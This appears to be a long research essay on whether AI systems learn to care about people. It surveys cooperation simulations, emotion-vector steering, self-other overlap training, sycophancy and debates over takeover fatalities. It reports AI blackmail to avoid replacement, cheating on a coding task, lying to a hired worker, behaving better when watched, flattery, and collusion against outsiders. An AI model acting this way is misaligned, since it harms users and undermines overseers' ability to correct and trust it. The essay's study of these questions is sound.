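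A longer shared history doesn't reliably make models cooperate more either. If dealing with the same companions made models fond of one another, cooperation should grow with the number of past rounds they can see. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied that number. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation mostly fell as the visible history grew, from 99.1% with one round to 25.3% with eighty. Gemma-3-12B almost always cooperated, even when it could see no past rounds.

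### Simulated tribes

Some researchers have simulated small societies in which language-model agents live and die, which looks more like the evolution that the social argument describes. In *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated a band of prehistoric hunter-gatherers. The agents could gather plants safely or hunt animals that might injure them, and hunting together was safer and more successful than hunting alone. They could also talk, share food, rob, fight and have children.

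Zhou and colleagues gave each agent one of four moral types. Some agents cared about everyone, some about those who cared in return, some about relatives, and some only about themselves. Across 20 runs, the first two types had the most stable results. Selfish agents did badly, partly because they tended to destroy one another.

This is encouraging evidence that kind agents can survive among others. But it can't show that living among others makes agents kind, because the researchers assigned the moral types in the prompts and children inherited them unchanged. Whether kindness helps agents survive also depends on their environment. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) simulated groups of language models harvesting a shared resource. When the resource was plentiful, smaller models often survived longer if they started out selfish, because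 altruistic groups sometimes took too little and starved.

In a 2024 experiment, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes let agents' behaviour change between generations. The agents repeatedly chose how much to donate to one another. The more successful half survived each generation, and new agents devised their own strategies after receiving the survivors' advice. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those running on GPT-4o and did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5. Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule out that the models tended to rewrite strategies in a certain direction, whatever selection favoured. But the three societies changed differently under the same rules, so what each model had learned beforehand seems to have mattered more than living together.

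In any experiment with language models, a model that is kind to another may be repeating what it learned from people. Cannell's proposal to raise agents in simulated worlds without human records would isolate the effect of social life, but it would also remove a source of kindness that may be more reliable.

### Who counts as a companion?

Even when AIs learn to cooperate, they may do it at somebody else's expense. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Tian in which two agents selling in the same market used advice from a language model to coordinate their prices. The agents were cooperating in the game-theoretic sense, but this left their customers worse off.

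Most of the experiments so far also gave the agents only one another to cooperate with. Rats that grew up among another strain freed trapped strangers of that strain but ignored strangers of their own, so an AI's companions in training could matter a great deal. An AI that learned to cooperate among thousands of copies of itself would have had plenty of social experience, but none with people. Cooperation within a group need not extend beyond it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that helped one another, sometimes at a risk to their own tasks, while working together against the interests of an outside company.

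## Does learning from people make an AI care about them?

If language models learned their kindness to one another from people, people may be a better source of caring than other AIs. A model trains on more human writing than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes, and its developers then reward it for answers that people like. This training could teach it to care about people, or only to understand them well enough to exploit them.

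### What training could pass on

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict human-written text. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) explains why this probably involves representing feelings. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that represents the customer's mood will predict the next sentence better. If a con artist in a novel telephones a lonely old man, the model has to represent both the old man's hopes and the con artist's plans for the old man's savings. Training rewards the model equally for predicting either character.

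In the second stage, developers train the model to play one character, usually a helpful assistant. They often show people pairs of replies, train a second network to predict which reply people will prefer, and reward the model for replies that this network scores highly.

A model could at least learn from these stages what caring looks like. It could also develop a habit of acting caringly, or come to want people to be well. The habit and the motive are hard to tell apart until the model meets a situation where the usual kind words would do harm, or where nobody will reward it for helping.

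There is good evidence that models can recognise caring. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) trained simple detectors to recognise empathy from the internal activity of three small models. One was a version of Llama trained to drop its safety guardrails, yet its detector scored 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows only that the model can tell empathic text from other text, which a person can do without caring about anyone. The paper goes further and takes the score as strong evidence of genuine empathic reasoning.

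*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, finds that models do better on tests of understanding feelings than on tests of sharing them. These tests are almost entirely written, so even a high score for sharing feelings might only mean that the model knew what someone who shared the feeling would write. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) detected a user's emotion from a small model's internal state with 63.6% accuracy, but the emotion only partly carried over into the model's replies, and negative emotions faded most. That may not be a fault, since a good nurse stays calm when a patient panics.

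Caring behavior can also be shallow. In *MATE* (2025), 29 young Koreans talked to a chatbot whose main failings were a formulaic tone and validation that could have been meant for anyone.

### Sutskever, Hinton and LeCun

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that companies should build an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He said there was a case that this would be easier than building an AI that cares only about human life, "because the AI itself will be sentient". He pointed to mirror neurons and to human empathy for animals, and suggested that such empathy emerges because "we model others with the same circuit" that we use to model ourselves. He said brains do this because it is the most efficient way.

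Yudkowsky explained human empathy in much the same way but expected an AI to model people separately. Sutskever's case therefore depends on whether efficient learning would also lead a machine to model people with the circuit it uses to model itself. He also told Patel that he knew of no good hypothesis for how evolution gave people their social desires, though he felt strongly that they were "baked in". If they are, a shared circuit is only part of why people care about one another, and engineers might also have to supply something like Byrnes's social drives.

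Patel objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, so an AI that cared about sentient life might give people little weight. Sutskever accepted that caring about sentient life might not be the best goal, and said it would help to cap the power of the strongest systems. His explanation strengthens the objection, because if an AI feels for others by using its model of itself, it should feel most for other AIs, which resemble it most.

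Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, doesn't expect AI to start caring about people on its own. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports a talk Hinton gave in Las Vegas that August. He expects any smart AI to try to stay alive and gain control. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby", so he wants companies to build something like maternal instincts into AI. He thinks most AIs with this instinct would not want to remove it, because they wouldn't want us to die. As in the example of Gandhi and the pill, this reasoning applies only once an AI has the instinct, and Hinton has said it isn't clear to him how engineers could build it in.

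Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that this was a simplified version of his own proposal. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* (2025), he would hardwire AI systems to act only to complete the objectives people gave them, within guardrails. The two most important guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, and simpler ones would include not running people over. But these two can conflict, since a mother who submitted to her toddler would let him play in the road. Someone would also have to define empathy precisely enough to hardwire it, and Byrnes's difficulty in writing a reward function suggests that this would be hard.

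Robert Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, adds that an AI can use its understanding of people against them. In a 2023 test, an AI tried to hire a worker to solve a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the AI said it had a vision impairment. To tell that lie, it had to predict that the worker would refuse if he knew the truth. Nobody had designed this ability into it. Wright cites a study in which GPT-3 answered 40% of classic questions about other people's minds correctly and GPT-4 answered 95%. He worries that AIs could come to understand us better than we understand them.

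### Does a model use the same circuits for itself and for us?

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found evidence that bears on Sutskever's premise. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The result was an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity whose strength they could then measure as the model processed any text.

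They used a similar method on conversations. The model's patterns for the user's emotions while the user was speaking were very similar to its patterns for the assistant's emotions while the assistant was speaking. The same patterns appeared when two invented characters talked. The model therefore has no separate set of emotion concepts for its own character, much as Sutskever would expect. But while one speaker is talking, the model represents the other speaker's emotions with a different, almost unrelated set of patterns. So the model uses different patterns for a frightened user's fear and the assistant's own emotion while the assistant is answering, which is when shared patterns would matter most for how the assistant treats the user.

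In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Robyn Wyrick (2025) looked for shared circuits in much smaller networks. Wyrick trained them on a game in which Frog and Toad lose energy as they cross rough ground. If either runs out, both are soon stuck, but one can give up a unit of energy so that the other gains two. The training data contained about six million positions, each labelled with roughly the best move for Frog. Wyrick then looked for units in the networks that became more active when either character was in distress. In one network, a unit's average activity was 0.003 when neither was in distress, 0.054 when Frog was, 0.039 when Toad was and 0.129 when both were.

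Wyrick compares such units to mirror neurons, but a unit that merely detected the number 9 would look the same, because the game used 9 to mark distress in both characters. It is also discouraging that the units' main pathway led to leaping ahead, which protects Frog. A second pathway combined them with units that could tell the characters apart and led to helping, and a third led to helping without using the mirror-like units. The mirror-like pattern was strongest early in training and faded as the networks got better at the game. Wyrick had also labelled helping as the right answer in some positions, so the results don't show whether the networks would have chosen to help without those labels.

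### Bringing self and other closer together

Engineers can also push a model's representations of itself and others together. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, used pairs of short prompts. In one, the model had the goal of stealing an item and needed to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob had the goal of stealing it and the model needed to suggest a room to Bob. Training reduced the difference between the model's internal activity on the two prompts:

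loss = average of (activity for self − activity for Bob)².

If three units had activities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for the model itself and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 for Bob, the loss would be (0.04 + 0 + 0.16)/3, or about 0.067. It would be zero if the activities were identical.

The researchers then tested the models on a longer story. The model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal an expensive object, only the model knows where it is, and Bob asks which room to try. Sending him to the wrong room counts as deception. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers, with the last column showing a different story about a treasure hunt:

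| Model | Before training | When asked to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 | 99.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 | 100 | 9.4 | 0 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100 | 100 | 2.7 | 0 |

The models' behaviour changed a great deal, although Mistral's honesty did not carry over to the treasure hunt. When Bob had seen an object in a different place, the models could still say where he thought it was at least 95% of the time on average, so they had not simply confused themselves with him.

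It is less clear why the training worked. In Gemma, the overlap increased only in a different kind of layer from the ones the researchers first checked. A critic on the forum LessWrong suggested that the training just made the models more likely to give the more obvious answer. Vaiana replied that the training prompts didn't say what was in any room, and that the loss pushed both sides towards each other equally, so the models could just as well have become more deceptive. But he agreed that the team had not shown that the change in behaviour generalises robustly, and it had not compared the method with ordinary training on honest answers. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) calls the method "primarily intuition-driven".

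Even if the method makes models honest, being honest is different from caring about people. A nurse who cares about an old man might well lie to a burglar in his house, sending the burglar to the wrong room to protect the old man.

In a second experiment, Carauleanu and colleagues trained an agent that earned rewards for luring another agent into a trap. After overlap training, it moved much like an agent with no reason to deceive, although it could still earn rewards for trapping. This may not mean that it cared about the other agent, because the training had made its internal activity similar whether or not the other agent was in view. It may have learned to act as if it were alone, in which case it wouldn't help the other agent either.

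### Emotion concepts and conduct

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether emotion vectors affect what Claude does. They first asked the model to choose between activities in pairs drawn from a list of 64, then scored its preferences the way chess federations rate players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. With a gap that wide, the model should choose the first almost every time. The assistant character clearly prefers not to help cheat elderly people, at least when asked.

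The character also seems to respond to more than a user's mood. In one test, a user felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. When the dose was 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, the "terrified" vector was much stronger just before the reply, even though the user sounded just as cheerful. A model that only mirrored feelings would have missed the danger. But a model could also recognise an overdose because it had learned what a good assistant would say next.

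The researchers then strengthened or weakened individual vectors while the model worked, which they call steering. In one story, the assistant learns from company emails that another AI will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of trials. When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector by a twentieth of the usual size of the model's activity, the model blackmailed him in 72%. When they strengthened "calm" by the same amount instead, the rate was 0%.

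People also behave worse when they are desperate, so this doesn't show that the assistant's kindness is fake. The researchers also don't claim that the model feels anything. They found patterns relevant to the text it is processing or about to write, but no lasting emotional state. Still, a fairly small intervention was enough to overcome whatever makes the assistant decent. In another experiment, strengthening "desperate" made the model cheat on a programming task, though nothing it wrote looked desperate.

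In all of a varied set of conversations, the "loving" vector became stronger just before the assistant replied, including when the user had called its last answer useless. But strengthening the vector did not always make the model better for people. One user believed their paintings predicted disasters and had become afraid to paint. The model normally suggested coincidence and proposed a test, but with a stronger vector it called the paintings a profound gift. With a weaker vector, the model flattered users less but became harsher.

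### Approval and flattery

Training on approval can push a model towards flattery even if people prefer it only slightly. Suppose that raters choose a flattering reply over an accurate one 60% of the time, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. The network that predicts their choices will then score flattery higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. In a standard version of the training, the best policy multiplies the original odds of a flattering reply by

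e^(difference in score / β),

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds go up by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that originally flattered half the time would end up doing so about 98% of the time, although 40% of the raters' choices went the other way.

Real training has other safeguards, but they can fail. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the reward that had limited flattery. *Under Pressure* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained on human approval systematically agree with users' stated views, and that instructions alone don't easily prevent this.

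In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more. Their approval therefore rewarded the model for making their relationships worse, while someone who cared about them would have risked annoying them by disagreeing.

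Critics have sometimes overstated the harm of approval training. A 2025 paper argued that it unintentionally teaches models to mislead the people who rate them. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll concluded that major bugs may explain much of that paper's evidence. When they corrected one of the paper's experiments, they found no support for the claim.

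### How firmly does the character hold?

A small amount of training can replace a helpful character with a harmful one. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Its answers sometimes included the claim that AIs should enslave humans. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. So the model seems to have learned what sort of character would secretly write such code, and then played that character when answering other questions.

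Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern inside such models that was most active in text by morally dubious characters, and strengthening it made a normal model give harmful answers. They could also reverse the change by training on a few hundred harmless examples. This is encouraging for engineers, who may be able to restore a model's good character as easily as someone else can spoil it. But a person who had cared about others for years would be unlikely to turn against humanity after a few thousand pages of bad code.

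A model can also drift out of its helpful character during an ordinary conversation. In January 2026, Christina Lu and colleagues mapped 275 characters inside three open models and found that they differed mainly in how much they resembled the usual assistant. The models had a similar dimension before post-training, and it favoured helpful human roles such as consultants and coaches. This supports the idea that developers select a character the model has already learned from human writing. But the models tended to drift away from the assistant character when talking with emotionally vulnerable users, who most need it to stay kind.

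### Kindness under observation

Most of this evidence comes from tests, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an early version of Sonnet 4.5 for their blackmail experiment because the finished version recognised the test so readily that it never blackmailed anyone. Wright describes a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. The models came across a memo saying that they were still being evaluated and would not be deployed if they failed. Several of them followed their evaluators' wishes over their original instructions more often during the evaluation than after they seemed to have been deployed.

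Suppose a caring AI behaves well in 99% of tests, while a selfish AI behaves well in 98% if it thinks someone is watching but only 50% if it doesn't. If the AI suspects nothing, ten good results in a row multiply the odds that it cares by about 930. If it suspects every test, they multiply the odds by only 1.1.

An AI that cares about people might notice that it is being tested and behave no differently, so noticing a test isn't a sign of bad motives. But observers can't tell from good behaviour alone whether an AI cares about people or is behaving well only because it noticed the test.

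Researchers can try to read the model's reasoning instead, but that reasoning may not reveal what is influencing the model, as happened with the model that cheated when its "desperate" representation was strengthened. They can also suppress a model's internal signs that it thinks it is being tested. When Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5, the model behaved somewhat worse in some cases, which suggests that its good conduct depended partly on thinking it was being watched.

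## How much caring would be enough?

Suppose training leaves an AI with only a trace of the care that would lead a nurse to give up an evening for an old man. The AI would give up only a tiny share of its resources for people, but if it controlled the resources of many stars, that might be enough to keep everyone alive. This hope is harder to dismiss than the hope that AI will be as kind as humans, because it requires far less kindness.

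### Christiano's millionth

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training on human approval, argued for this weaker claim in 2023 in reply to Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Soares had argued that concern for strange minds of every kind is itself a human value, which most possible minds lack, and he and Yudkowsky make the same argument in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* Christiano didn't dispute this, but he objected to the suggestion that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them all for their atoms.

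Christiano defined kindness narrowly, as caring whether existing weak agents get what they want, and measured it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on this. He thought people would together spend much more than a millionth of theirs. He understood Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. For humanity today, a trillionth would be about $100 a year. He estimated that sparing people would take between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources.

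Christiano's main evidence was that the one intelligent species we know is kind in this sense, although evolution wasn't directed at producing kindness. People have many preferences that don't fit together neatly, and the more varied a mind's preferences are, the more likely it is that one of them is kind. Selection would be unlikely to remove a preference that takes so few resources to satisfy. AI systems also learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and their developers reward them for seeming kind. Christiano accepted that someone might put the chance of slight kindness at 50% or somewhat lower, but he thought putting it near zero was absurd.

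Yudkowsky listed about ten accidents that made humans kind, such as our ancestors not being smart enough to keep exact track of favours. Christiano answered that if ten separate things can each produce some kindness, another species will probably have a different ten. This is a good answer about aliens, but it is less convincing about machines if human kindness began with parental care, as de Waal thinks. Christiano also granted that evolution mostly shaped us before we were clever, whereas AI training continues as the AI gets smarter. He expects kindness to disappear if it is a serious handicap in training for long enough.

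### What would sparing people cost?

An AI that expanded its industry as fast as it could would probably make Earth unlivable. Ryan Greenblatt estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) that keeping people alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Over the long run, the AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it could reach. Keeping people only as digital copies might reduce the loss to a trillionth, though many people would count that as death.

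A simple calculation shows when slight caring is enough. Count everything the AI could ever obtain as 1. Let w be the value it puts on leaving people alone, c the share of its resources this would cost, and v the value of anything else it would like to do with people or with Earth. It leaves them alone if

w > c + v.

| The AI's situation | w | c + v | Does it leave people alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
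| It loses only a little time | 1 millionth | 1 billionth | Yes, by a factor of 1,000 |
| It is racing other AIs, and the delay would lose it 1% of everything | 1 millionth | 1 hundredth | No |
| It would like altered people twice as much | 1 millionth | 2 millionths | No |
| It values people at 1% of a galaxy, and sparing them costs one galaxy in a billion | 1 hundred-billionth | 1 billionth | No |

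The race may be the most likely of these problems. At first an AI would have only Earth's resources, so leaving Earth alone would mean giving up nearly everything it had. A patient AI with no rivals could accept that and wait until it could reach other stars, but an AI that was impatient or feared a rival might not. Competition would also tend to eliminate AIs that gave up that much, though it would hardly affect those that gave up only a billionth of their resources.

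The last row comes from an objection in the LessWrong discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If a peach is worth $5 to you and an apple 5 cents, you spend your whole fruit budget on peaches rather than setting aside 1% for apples. Similarly, an AI could prefer a living Earth to a dead one and still prefer an extra galaxy to either. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a tiny share of its wealth however rich it became. Another commenter thought this kind of caring was a human quirk that a superintelligence was unlikely to have.

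Much of Christiano's argument depends on who is right here. Humanity does behave as Greenblatt describes, but partly because it consists of billions of people with their own money. A conservationist can buy a forest without persuading the people who would rather have a golf course. A faint preference inside a single mind has no resources of its own, so stronger preferences may outweigh it every time. It would have more influence in a mind whose parts bargained with one another, or in a society of many AIs, some of them kind.

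Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else rewarded them for it. Allowing for cases in which a slight motive isn't enough, he lowers this to about 70%. One reader put the chance of such a motive at no more than 10 to 15%. These are all guesses. If misaligned AIs seized power, even Greenblatt would expect about half of all people to die, partly because killing them might help the AIs to win.

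### Caring about the wrong thing

Soares doubted that even people are kind in Christiano's sense. He wrote that he might pay $5 for all the fish to get what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. This is the case in the third row of the table. An AI can leave a preference unsatisfied, even one that takes very few resources to satisfy, because it would like something similar a little more.

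He also thought that an AI could satisfy people's preferences in many ways they would hate. It might grant every wish, and only the most careful people would survive. It might have to decide whether giving a baby what the baby wants includes letting the baby grow up. Christiano replied that most people who found their help unwelcome would try something else, and that an AI could find out that we don't want to die by asking us, even without a perfect theory of human welfare.

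Christiano seems right that an AI with the kindness he defined would avoid killing people. It is much less clear that a faint, accidental form of caring would be kindness in his sense. During the exchange, Soares moved slightly towards expecting that an AI with random goals might keep people alive but warp them.

Yudkowsky and Soares developed the objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They argue that an AI with some human values is quite different from an AI that has all of them but gives them a low weight. An AI with every human value except our love of novelty might repeat the same best day forever. Preferences also interfere with one another. Even people who want to preserve nature might remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might want to make similar improvements. Or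 it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

An AI would also have to care about us in particular. Yudkowsky compared our share of sunlight to $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune, and pointed out that Arnault would run out of money before he could spend $77 on each of three billion things, when the number of possible things is far larger. Commenters replied that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, and that people would only be asking to keep something they already have. People also aren't a random cause to an AI, since they built it and wrote most of what it learned from. But our prominence in its training could also lead an AI to want something unpleasant from us. A commenter on Soares's post asked why an AI with a trace of kindness wouldn't also have a trace of pleasure in its enemies' suffering.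 Christiano, who was arguing only against complete indifference, agreed that an AI might well care about people in ways that conflict with what they want.

An AI that was slightly kind might also stop being kind after thinking about its values. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared this to people who stopped believing in gods and didn't feel they were betraying their values when they stopped making offerings. A superintelligence might likewise decide that "weak agents that happen to exist" was a confused category, and prefer to create minds it liked better. Another commenter replied that an AI with any kindness would avoid a line of thought that ended in something horrible. Habryka answered that the result would horrify us but not the AI.

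### Niceness as leaving others alone

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a kind of niceness that may need less knowledge of what is good for people. ("Clippy" is a hypothetical AI that wants only paperclips.) A nice agent gives other agents' preferences some weight of their own. If aliens don't want to die, the agent has a reason not to kill them, even if it values nothing else they want. It would help them on their terms when this required little sacrifice, and would otherwise respect the boundaries between its affairs and theirs.

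Carlsmith imagines a group of law-abiding people who spend their money on paperclips and fill their garages with them. You might think this is a waste, but you wouldn't break in and put the garages to better use. A strict utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, has no such respect for other people's property, and the pleasure-maximising AI that Hendrycks feared would have none for us either. So an AI that cared intensely about happiness could be more dangerous than one that cared little about us but thought it should leave our planet to us.

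This answers some of Soares's worry, because leaving people alone takes less understanding than improving their lives. But the AI would still have to recognise what belongs to us. Carlsmith admits that such questions are hard, such as whether wild animals have rights to their territory. People have seldom thought that a forest belonged to the monkeys living in it. He also allows exceptions, since nobody may torture a child, even at home. An AI that made similar exceptions might shut our factory farms. Carlsmith is describing an ethic that many people hold, and doesn't predict that AIs will share it.

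### How people treat animals

Both sides cite how people treat animals, which can't reward us for kindness or punish us for cruelty. Christiano argued that people care a little about what cows want, and kill them only because they get something substantial from it.

Spending on conservation supports Christiano. *Financing Nature* (Deutz et al., 2020) estimated that the world spent $124 billion to $143 billion on conserving biodiversity in 2019, about 0.15% of its economic output. Much of this protects things people use, such as clean water and fisheries, but if only 1% of it was for the animals' own sake, that was at least 14 times his millionth. By 2024, according to the UN Environment Programme and the International Union for Conservation of Nature, protected areas covered 17.6% of the world's land and inland waters and 8.4% of the ocean. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which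 covers octopuses and crabs, set up a committee to examine whether ministers take proper account of animals' welfare.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that people wouldn't let an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took almost no resources. That is probably true, and an AI trained on human writing might feel the same about us.

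The figures for harm are much larger. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The European Union banned bare battery cages in 2012, but it still allows cages that give each hen 750 square centimetres, about a fifth more than a sheet of A4 paper. In 2019 IPBES, the intergovernmental scientific panel on biodiversity, reported that people had driven at least 680 vertebrate species to extinction since the sixteenth century. On land, the main cause of damage to nature today is people taking over the places where animals live, though few of them want the animals gone. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2023 that nearly $7 trillion a year goes into activities that directly harm nature, about 35 times what goes into projects that protect or restore it.

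People spend more than a millionth of their resources on the powerless, but they also do them enormous harm whenever they gain from it. The location of nature reserves fits this pattern. Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff found in 2009 that countries tend to protect land that is high, steep and far from roads and cities, where farming would earn little. If AIs treated us the same way, our fate would depend mainly on whether they had a use for the place where we live.

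Survival alone might not be enough either. Chickens are in no danger of dying out, but few people would want to live as they do. Someone can also care about chickens' suffering without caring whether chickens exist. One of Christiano's critics loathed factory farming and would have spent a large part of his resources to end it, but "would not bat an eyelid" at a future with no chickens.

Human sympathy can reach far beyond the group in which it evolved. Some people spend their lives campaigning for hens, which can't return the favour, so a large gap in power doesn't have to end all caring. But sympathy becomes less consistent as it extends further. American law requires slaughterhouses to make cattle and pigs insensible to pain before killing them, but the Department of Agriculture doesn't apply it to poultry, which makes up well over 90% of the land animals killed for food in the US. The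 empathy for animals that encourages Sutskever is therefore mixed evidence, since an AI whose sympathy developed among other AIs might see people as we see poultry.

People may also have learned to care for one another well only because the people being cared for could object. In a later LessWrong discussion, one user suggested that a medieval person with unlimited power would probably have made even loved ones miserable, and that it took centuries of complaints to improve how people care for each other. The people complaining often had some power to make others listen. Hens have no such power, and we still argue about what a good life for them would be. People could at least tell an AI what it was getting wrong, but that would help only if the AI cared enough to change.
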